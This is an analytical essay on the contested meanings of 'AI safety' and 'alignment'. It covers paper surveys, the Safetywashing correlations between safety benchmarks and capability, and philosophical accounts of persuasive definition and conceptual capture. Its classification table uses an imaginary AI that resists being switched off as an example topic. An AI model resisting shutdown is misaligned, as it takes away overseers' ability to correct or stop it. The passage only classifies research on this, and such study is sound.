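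The search term "robust" probably accounts for much of this breadth. Statisticians have long called a method robust if a few bad data points don't spoil it, and a paper on such a method need not use the phrase "AI safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required each paper to give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, but they judged this themselves. They also left out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction did much of their early writing, and they list this among their limitations. Their review is good evidence that technical researchers work on many hazards besides extinction, but weaker evidence of what people mean by "AI safety".

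A 2020 survey, also called *AI Safety*, drew the boundary more widely still. Mislav Juric, Agneza Sandic and Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb made AI ethics a branch of AI safety, and put fairness under the technical problem of specifying what a system is for. That same year, Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that researchers did not often consider fairness a safety problem. The survey shows that some computer scientists already classed fairness as safety before the public quarrel of 2023.

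The table applies each study's rules to three imaginary papers.

| Study | A biased hiring program | A classifier confused by noisy data | An AI that resists being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Not found, unless the paper also mentions safety, robustness or alignment | Safety, in the largest group | Safety, in the smallest group |
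| Roytburg and Miller | Ethics | Safety | Safety |
| Silva and Oduro | Ethics | Reliability | Safety |

The studies all count work on AI that resists being switched off as safety research. They differ over how much else to include, and this affects their totals far more than any error by a language model.

Silva and Oduro measured the difference directly on 4,317 papers that both teams had classified. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, Silva and Oduro's method put 81% in the same class. Of those that Roytburg and Miller called safety, it put only 27% in the same class and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two teams therefore largely agree on what AI ethics is but disagree on what AI safety is, so a growth rate from one study and a homophily figure from the other do not describe the same field.

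"Alignment" has taken in more fairness research than "safety" has, at least in language technology. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska examined 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. They grouped the papers by the words in their abstracts:

| What the papers treat alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Satisfying people's preferences | 75 |
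| Matching values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Reducing bias and unfairness | 45 |
| Obeying safety constraints | 32 |
| Suiting individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Being factual and consistent | 17 |

Among the alignment papers that Dönmez and Falenska reviewed, more treat alignment as fairness than as safety, and some of the 32 safety papers include bias and ethics under "safety". The selection favours this result, because they started with 497 papers and kept only those about text that had a social focus. When human readers labelled the papers by the behaviour each was meant to produce, the most common label was "underspecified", so many alignment researchers evidently don't say what they are aligning a model to do.

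### When a safety score measures ability

Companies usually support claims about safety with benchmark scores. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether these scores measure anything besides a model's capability. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. They feared that safetywashing, or passing off a more capable model as a safer one, would be easy if larger models got higher safety scores anyway.

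They gave each model a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the twelve scores that varied most across models. For chat models, this combination captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

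Next they ranked 26 chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. With *n* models and no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th for capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

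| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
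| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with bioweapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. The results did not match the usual divisions between research camps. The benchmarks that followed capability included tests of alignment with human preferences and tests for supervising systems smarter than people, both of which matter a great deal to researchers on advanced AI. Scores on the main tests of bias did not closely follow capability, so a company couldn't easily improve them by building a more capable model.

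A small change in a formula can decide whether a benchmark measures safety or ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*),

where *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. A lower score is better. Take a weak model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and a strong one that is always 99% sure and right 99% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part gives the weak model 0.24 and the strong one about 0.01. The strong model seems far more honest about its uncertainty, when it only knows more. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part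 alone had one of 20.1%.

### Objections to the safetywashing test

A property can correlate with capability and still be a real safety property. If more capable models also make fewer factual errors, their users are better off in that respect. Ren and colleagues can accept this, because their advice is mainly that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. But a property that improves with scale may not improve fast enough, so somebody still has to check it.

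A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Their low figures are also less certain than their high ones. With 26 models, a standard approximation puts the true correlation for Discrim-Eval between just below zero and a little over 60%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some of the models are related. The same method gives about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench. The evidence that some safety tests follow capability is therefore stronger than the evidence that bias tests don't.

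The strongly negative results raise another problem. The WMDP benchmark tests dangerous knowledge and then reverses the score, so a more capable model does worse almost automatically. Ren and colleagues say that such tests are not prone to safetywashing, and a developer indeed can't improve this score by making a model smarter. But a developer could improve it by making the model less knowledgeable in general, so the benchmark needs to be paired with a test of ordinary ability.

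Some researchers use these benchmarks properly, by comparing two safety methods on the same model. Capability then stays roughly constant, so even the Brier score can be informative. Ren and colleagues argue that people tend to ignore rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. For example, the bias test BBQ includes one set of questions only as a comparison, and scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented scores on it as evidence of safety.

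That example shows misuse, but the correlations alone show only that misuse would be easy. Ren and colleagues suggest that misuse happens because work by well-known safety researchers counts as safety by default, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants. They did not measure how often each of these happens. "Around half" describes only the benchmarks they chose, which left out subjects without established tests, such as hidden backdoors in models, so it is not an estimate of how much safety research is really capability research.

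The figures also go out of date quickly. Some image and language tests that once measured a distinct weakness now mostly track general performance, and Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as training methods change. Citing their numbers for a model released in 2026 assumes that the correlations found among 2024 chat models still hold.

Silva and Oduro cite Ren and colleagues' safetywashing argument as a reason to exclude general reliability improvements from their safety class. The argument has thus influenced how other researchers count safety research, as well as how they judge safety benchmarks.

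Ren and colleagues also propose defining "AI safety", in machine-learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate by measurement from general improvements in capability. This would stop a developer from calling every better model a safer one, but it would make the meaning of "safety" change whenever the models do. On their 2024 figures, reducing bias in a hiring program could qualify as safety research. If larger models later became fairer without special effort, the same work would no longer qualify, even if employers were still using the old program to reject women.

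## How to tell capture from legitimate broadening

Two people can accept the same figures on how the word "safety" is used and still disagree about whether its change of meaning was capture or legitimate broadening. Philosophers have studied such disagreements for decades, mostly over words such as "culture", "racism" and "marriage". Their accounts suggest what evidence would help in disputes over AI terms, but don't settle them.

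### Does "AI safety" already include bias?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would agree that their field aims to prevent harm from AI systems. A program that rejects women because they are women harms them. So researchers who define the field this way but don't count such a program as a safety problem are misapplying their own concept, like a doctor who defines disease as any disorder of the body but doesn't count tooth decay. On this view, someone who starts to include bias is applying the existing concept more consistently, not capturing the term.

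The argument depends on what researchers really profess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer four published definitions as evidence, but three of them are narrower than "any harm". The 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues and a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, both refer to "unintended" behaviour, so they would cover a hiring program that learned its bias by accident but not one whose owner wanted it to reject women. The American AI Safety Institute referred to "advanced AI", which excludes a simple hiring program. Only the fourth definition, the opening of the Wikipedia entry, covers both versions of the program.

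Even researchers who do profess the wide definition could remove the inconsistency by changing either their practice or the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts, to argue that the practice should change. In their view, a concept of AI safety has two purposes. It should explain why typical AI safety projects belong to one field, and it should help reduce the harm that AI does.

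They argue that a definition limited to catastrophe serves the first purpose badly. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and its methods depend little on the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text that contained them. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss this common cause. A definition limited to engineering would leave out theoretical work that everyone counts as AI safety, such as research on whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power.

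This is a good argument against a sharp boundary between bias and catastrophe, but it doesn't show that "any harm from AI" is the best boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that a wider definition would include projects with nothing in common, yet "preventing harm from computers" is wider and has an equally clear aim.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and a third considers only engineering methods. They conclude that the unrestricted community would prevent the most harm. That almost follows from the set-up, since choosing the best projects from a full list can't turn out worse than choosing the best from part of it.

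Real funders don't choose so well, and a definition won't change that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is much easier to do and assess. A funder with a broad mandate might therefore favour research on bias because its results are visible, even if research on catastrophe would prevent more harm. They answer that research on catastrophe would still come first if it had more merit, though they suspect it doesn't. But merit is hard to judge when the research aims to prevent something that has never happened.

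They would still object if researchers on extinction gave up the word "safety" and took another name, because they say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and the same conferences to publish both kinds of research. So part of their disagreement with someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for separate projects, is about how to organise research, and no choice of words would resolve that part.

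### When a new definition changes the subject

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a concept too far from ordinary usage "risks simply changing the subject". The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised this worry in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague concepts with exact ones. Strawson thought that an exact definition of a new concept does not help someone puzzled by the old one. Similarly, someone who asks whether AI might kill everyone learns nothing from a report that a model now treats women fairly, even if both subjects are called "safety".

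Sally Haslanger answers this kind of worry by looking at what a concept is for. If the revised concept serves the purpose of the old one, the subject is still the same. Herman Cappelen replies that topics are less fine-grained than definitions, so two people can both be talking about poverty even if they draw the poverty line in different places.

Both replies allow for broadening, but how much they allow depends on how we describe the purpose or the topic. Work on fairness continues the purpose of "AI safety" if that purpose was to reduce harm from AI, but it is a different subject if the purpose was to prepare governments for machines that people can't control.

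*Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein 1998) discusses the same problem in science. Followers of Ptolemy defined a planet partly by its path around the earth, and followers of Copernicus by its path around the sun. The Copernicans could point at the planets to show that they were still talking about the same things. Nobody can point at safety, so for abstract words Aberdein looks for a core meaning that the new definition preserves. "Freedom from unacceptable harm" is a plausible core for "safety". It covers both discrimination and extinction but not a general improvement in a model's abilities, so critics of safetywashing have a strong case whichever community they belong to.

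The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described a related mistake in 1970, which he called conceptual stretching. As scholars compared more countries, they applied familiar terms to cases that lacked some of the terms' defining features. Sartori's remedy was to drop a defining feature whenever a term had to cover more cases. The safety engineers' definition, "unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment", can be broadened this way. If it ends at "harm", it also covers discrimination, and this is legitimate as long as everyone understands that the term is now less specific.

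Stretching occurs when people widen a word but still rely on everything it used to imply. Suppose a company calls its chatbot safe because it rarely insults anyone. If customers assume that engineers have estimated how likely and how severe injuries are, the company benefits from a definition it hasn't met.

### Definitions that borrow approval

Charles Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for one that changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force. CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his 1938 example, in which two people discuss a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and reading, and concludes he lacks culture. The other says he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than many people. The second speaker has changed what "culture" describes but still uses it as praise.

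Aberdein points out that redefining a term isn't always a trick. Gandhi is supposed to have defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated don't hate the victor, and few people would feel cheated by that. Aldous Huxley had brewers give a less respectable definition, in which "true temperance" meant a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

According to Aberdein, whether a new definition is legitimate depends on how people argue for it. They must make clear that they are relying on a theory of their own, justify the change, and explain why the old word, rather than a new one, should have the new meaning. A definition needs much more defence when an argument's conclusion depends on it than when it is offered as an aphorism.

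"Safe" and "aligned" both express approval, so they are easy to use in this way. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper partly met Aberdein's standard because it acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of hired raters and the company's researchers. An advertisement that just called the model "aligned" would not, because readers might think the model shared their values.

Aberdein also rejects the philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson's easier standard, which allows any redefinition that has a theory behind it and affects only borderline cases. A new definition can create the borderline cases that justify it. If someone calls unfair lending a safety problem and others object, he can cite the dispute as proof that the meaning of "safety" was never clear. Researchers who used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction could make the same argument.

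### What the earlier users lose

A redefinition can be open and reasonable and still leave some people worse off. *Hermeneutical disarmament* (Morgan, 2024) describes how people can become less able to understand or communicate something because a word's meaning has changed. Most changes in meaning don't do this. For example, when "meat" stopped meaning food in general, English speakers still had the word "food".

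"Emotional labour" is a more harmful case. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term for the work employees do on their own feelings to produce feelings in others, as when a flight attendant stays friendly with an abusive passenger. Many people now use it for housework, childcare and keeping in touch with relatives. Morgan imagines Bella, who works with customers and knows only the newer meaning. Bella thinks of her effort as good manners, blames herself for finding it hard, and never joins her colleagues in asking for recognition or pay.

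Morgan gives several reasons why it may not be enough for Bella to describe her work in other words. Another word may have different connotations. For example, left-wing opponents of the state liked "libertarian" because it linked their views to liberty, while "anarchist" suggests disorder. Coining a word takes effort, and spreading it takes more. People may lose interest in a long description. And people like Bella, who never learn the distinction, don't know that there is anything to describe.

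By this standard, people worried about extinction haven't lost much as "safety" has broadened, because they can still say "extinction risk", which is short and which almost anyone can understand. They may have lost more when "alignment" changed. A student who learns that alignment means training chatbots to give answers people like could miss the question of whether a machine has the goals its makers intended or only behaves as if it did.

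It is sometimes justified to lose a distinction. When many countries opened marriage to same-sex couples, people who valued only heterosexual unions lost a convenient word for what they valued. Morgan considers this a good result, because it is unfortunate to have a common word that marks heterosexual relationships as uniquely valuable. So proving that a term was captured doesn't settle whether the earlier distinction was worth keeping.

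In *Linguistic Hijacking*, Anderson (2020) describes a more specific kind of loss, in which dominant groups misuse the words that marginalised groups rely on to describe their oppression, and the misuse spreads ignorance about that oppression. Anderson's main example is the claim that affirmative action is "racist", which treats racism as any difference in treatment by race and ignores unequal power.

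Anderson explains such changes through deference, the willingness to let someone else correct one's use of a word. For each word, the strength of one person's deference to another is the probability that the first would accept the second's correction if they discussed it. A person's meaning depends on the meanings of those they defer to, weighted by these strengths. The simplest version is a weighted average:

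*m* = Σ *w*(*j*) × *m*(*j*) ÷ Σ *w*(*j*),

where *w*(*j*) is the strength of deference to person *j*, and *m*(*j*) is 1 if that person uses the first of two meanings and 0 if they use the second. Suppose an official would accept correction from a company's scientist with probability 0.6 and from a fairness researcher with probability 0.2. If the scientist uses "safety" only for catastrophes and the researcher uses it for all harm, the official ends up three-quarters of the way towards the scientist's usage (0.6 ÷ 0.8). People with prestige can therefore shift a word's meaning without planning to, simply because others trust them. Anderson expects such drift to favour dominant groups.

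The full charge of hijacking fits "AI safety" poorly. Researchers on racial bias have mostly written about "ethics" and "fairness" at AI conferences, so "safety" wasn't their main word for describing oppression. The charge would fit "bias" better if, say, companies began using that word mainly for a chatbot's reluctance to offend, and people who had suffered discrimination could no longer use it to explain what had happened to them.

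Anderson also acknowledges that judging that a term has been hijacked requires a background theory. White supremacists could claim that critical race theorists have hijacked "racism", and Anderson answers that the white supremacists are wrong about what racism is. The communities arguing over AI have no agreed theory of safety they could use to settle their dispute.

Their argument may instead be what the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. Two people who disagree about whether a champion racehorse is an "athlete" may agree on every fact about the horse and disagree only about how to use the word. Likewise, "bias is a safety problem" and "bias is not a safety problem" can both be true as their speakers mean them. Anderson adds that such debates can matter even when neither speaker gives way, because the audience may change whom it defers to.

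### Five tests

Aberdein notes that if people accused of a misleading definition have no way to defend themselves, others can use the accusation to discredit reasonable arguments. The same is true of accusations of capture. The following five tests combine ideas from the accounts above, though none of the philosophers proposed them as a set. Each relies on an observation that could either confirm or refute the accusation.

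*Can people still express the earlier meaning with a current term?* Researchers could give officials, journalists and students a sentence containing the proposed substitute, such as "existential safety", and ask which of several failures the term covers. If most choose the intended ones, people who used the old term in its earlier sense can still make themselves understood. If respondents need a paragraph of explanation first, the substitute doesn't fully replace the old term.

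One test is whether the new cases share the feature or the methods that grouped the old ones. The shared feature should be written down first, and then experts who don't know the study's purpose should use it to sort old, new and unrelated cases. If most of the unrelated cases also fit, the feature is too broad to justify extending the term. Methods are shared if a technique built for the old problem also works on the new one. For example, filtering the training data might reduce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs.

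*Did money, mandate or reputation move with the word?* Budgets, grant calls and job descriptions from before and after the change would show whether money or mandate moved. If a government creates a new fund for fairness under the name "safety" and doesn't cut its spending on preventing catastrophes, funding has grown but none has been transferred. Reputation is harder to trace, but an experiment could test whether people trust a product more when its maker calls it "aligned".

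One test is whether anyone argued for the change openly. The evidence would be a document that states the old and new meanings, gives the reason for keeping the word, and reached the people who relied on the old meaning. A definition in a technical appendix doesn't inform customers who see only the advertisement.

*Does the verdict hold with another baseline?* Repeating the other four tests from a different starting point in the term's history will show this. If "safety" looks captured only when its history begins with the catastrophe researchers, the verdict depends on the choice of baseline.

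A change counts as capture only if it fails the tests of both expression and gain. Shared features and open argument help justify a change. They may show that it was worthwhile, even though they don't restore the meaning earlier users lost.

None of the tests depends on intent, because intent affects how much we should blame people but not whether a distinction has disappeared. Stevenson, as CNRS quotes him, thought that people use persuasive definitions "consciously or unconsciously", and neither Morgan nor Anderson requires anyone to have planned the change. The people who spread the wider sense of "emotional labour" probably didn't mean to take anything from flight attendants, but Bella's difficulty is the same either way.

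Intent is also difficult to prove, because people rarely announce it. Morgan found an exception in Murray Rothbard, an American defender of free markets, who wrote with satisfaction that his side "had captured a crucial word from the enemy", namely "libertarian". There is no comparable admission in the disputes over AI, only Yudkowsky's guess about bias researchers and some later recollections of a euphemism.

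### Applying the tests to four cases

The table gives the answers that present evidence supports, and marks what is unknown.

| Test | Fairness under "safety" | Extinction risk under "safety" | Product training under "alignment" | "Security" replacing "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people still express the earlier meaning? | Yes, with "extinction risk" or "existential risk" | Partly: engineers have "functional safety", but public understanding of it is unknown | Partly: "intent alignment" exists, but outsiders' understanding of it is unknown | Yes, since everyone can still say "safety" |
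| Do the new cases share features or methods? | Yes for harm; partly for methods | Yes for harm; partly for methods | Yes for training a model to comply; no for only adding knowledge | Yes for misuse; for accidents, only in the sense of national security |
| Did money, mandate or reputation move? | Some mandates widened; transfer of money unknown | Influence grew; how much the word contributed is unknown | A gain in reputation is plausible but unmeasured | The stated mandate changed in Britain; effect on spending unknown |
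| Did anyone argue for it openly? | Yes | Partly: some did, while others recall a euphemism | Partly: important papers stated their criteria | Partly: ministers gave reasons but denied that the work would change |
| Does the verdict survive another baseline? | Yes: none of the three baselines shows capture | No: one baseline makes extinction the original subject | No: early definitions of "alignment" conflict | Yes |
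| Verdict | Broadening | Broadening; capture not shown | Closest to capture, but not proven | A change of name and stated remit, not capture |

Broadening "safety" to include fairness is the easiest case to call legitimate. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for it in *Science*, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini explained at length why they would keep the old word. Even if bias researchers had taken money meant for work on extinction risk, the change wouldn't be capture, because the people who lost the money could still say what it had been for.

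It is unclear whether research on extinction risk benefits from the reputation of safety engineering when it is called "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli note that theoretical research on catastrophe now shares a name with a discipline whose standards often serve as evidence that a product meets legal requirements. Engineers can use the more specific term "functional safety", but passengers and patients will hear only that a product is "safe". Nobody seems to have measured whether talk of AI safety leads the public to expect engineering standards. If it does, companies that sell AI are more likely to benefit from the confusion than researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone.

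Calling product training "alignment" comes closest to capture because it plausibly both obscures a useful distinction and benefits companies. The difference between a machine that wants to help and one that only appears to is hard to explain briefly, and companies gain if customers don't think about it. A fairly cheap study could test this. Researchers would tell people that a company's model is "aligned" and ask which statements follow: that people liked its answers, that it obeys its operator, that it has good goals, or that it will stay safe as it becomes more capable. If many chose the last two, companies would be getting credit for results they haven't shown. But Stuart Russell's 2014 definition already covered ordinary machines, so even that finding wouldn't prove that anyone had taken the word from its original users.

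The British institute's change to "security" is a different kind of event, because the government dropped the word "safety" without redefining it. Researchers who study accidents can still call their subject safety, but they may lose official support, which would show in budgets and work plans. Computer security specialists might have the best reason to complain about the word itself, since their term now also covers chemical weapons and loss of human control, though they still have "cybersecurity".

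### A word that became a group's name

A term can drift with little argument about its definition, as "mechanistic interpretability" did. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the phrase to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. At the time, researchers usually explained an image classifier by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to its answer. Olah wanted a name for a different approach, working out how the connections inside a network produce its behaviour.

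Saphra and Wiegreffe find four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model. One such mechanism helps a language model continue the sequence ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and copying what came after it. A looser meaning covers any study of a model's internals, including studies that only find correlations. A third covers any work by the community that calls itself mechanistic, many of whose members came from AI safety. The widest covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

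A separate community had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016 and held its first dedicated workshop in 2018. When the mechanistic researchers moved from images to language in 2021, they reinvented some of that community's methods and repeated its debates about correlation and causation. Two similar experiments could then get different labels because their authors had different colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the older community now has financial and social incentives to call its own work mechanistic.

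Capture is unlikely here because researchers can still express the strict meaning easily, by saying "causal" and explaining the rest in a sentence. This holds even though researchers' standing did change with the word's use. Nobody needed to argue for the wider meanings either. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the looser technical meaning may have been inevitable, because nobody can work out how a network functions without inspecting its parts. The group meaning fails the test of shared features, because we can't infer anything definite about a paper's methods from who wrote it.

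The evidence for this history is limited. Saphra and Wiegreffe classed papers by their lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks, so part of the divide they describe comes from how they sorted the papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes a clash between the two communities but reports that academic researchers have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the older community has embraced it. Counting how often members of each community used the term for their own work each year would help settle the question.

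"AI safety" may have become a group's name in a similar way. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues proposed treating it as one, and Richard Ren and colleagues complained that work by well-known safety researchers counts as safety by default. Researchers could test this by giving experts a set of abstracts, some with the authors' names and some without, and asking which are about safety. If the names changed many of the answers, the experts would be using "safety" partly to mean "by safety people", and a debate about definitions would miss much of how they use the word.

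### Does anyone own a word?

A sceptic could object that "capture" assumes somebody owned the word, and nobody owns "safety". Engineers took it from ordinary English, as did the people worried about extinction and the staff who remove abuse from social media. A group that started using it a few years earlier has no right to stop others from using it differently. The complaint is especially weak from researchers who preferred the vagueness of "AI safety" when it helped them.

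Losing a useful distinction does harm, whoever owned the word. Morgan counts a change as harmful if it sets back someone's interest in understanding or being understood, even if nobody owned the word or did anything wrong. Rothbard's movement, for example, lost the word "liberal" to supporters of the welfare state before it won "libertarian" from left-wing libertarians. Each group was inconvenienced by losing its word, whether or not it had owned it.

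Some of the harm falls on outsiders too. Fearnley and Habli cite the argument that merging safety with other valuable properties makes it harder to weigh them against each other. For example, a filter against toxic language might also block harmless messages in African American English. If "safety" covers both the filter's purpose and its effect on those speakers, a report that the filter "improved safety" hides the conflict between the two. An official who relies on that report could make a worse decision, even without having heard of the quarrel between the research communities.

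This reply doesn't give the earlier users a veto, because the newcomers may gain a useful word. People who do unnoticed work at home, for example, can now call it "emotional labour". The newcomers' gain has to be weighed against the earlier users' loss, and both depend on what each group needs to say and how easily it could say it in other words.

### New terms, qualifiers and stated definitions

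Morgan thinks that people who need a name for something should usually coin one instead of taking a word that others are using well. This spares the earlier users any loss. It is good advice for newcomers but comes too late for "AI safety" and "alignment", whose earlier users would now have to coin new terms themselves. They have already tried "existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism". The first is precise enough for a specialist, but its definition widened within a few years. The second is clearer but would be hard to use in the name of a government department. A new term also starts without the public recognition that made the old one worth having.

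Qualifiers need less explanation, because people already know half of the phrase. "Catastrophic AI safety", "functional safety" and "intent alignment" all keep a familiar word. But a qualifier can make the word's original meaning sound like a special case. Rothbard complained that his allies had been reduced, "rather feebly", to calling themselves "true" or "classical" liberals. Morgan adds that "libertarian socialist" is too little known to be much use with a general audience. A qualifier also works only when people include it, and headline writers often leave it out.

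Fearnley and Habli ask researchers, practitioners and policymakers to be explicit about what they mean by "safety". A stated definition is the easiest remedy and can be very exact, but it helps only people who read it. It is therefore most useful in documents that people have to follow, such as laws, contracts, grant calls and safety cases. A grant call could say that it funds research on loss of control and biological weapons, and that another programme funds research on discrimination. Applicants would then know where to apply, whatever they thought "safety" ought to mean.

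Companies need a stricter rule, because their customers seldom read the technical report. In public, a company could say what it tested and who judged the results instead of calling a model "aligned". For example, it could say that forty contractors preferred the new model's answers to the old one's. Few people would mistake that for a promise about machines more intelligent than humans.
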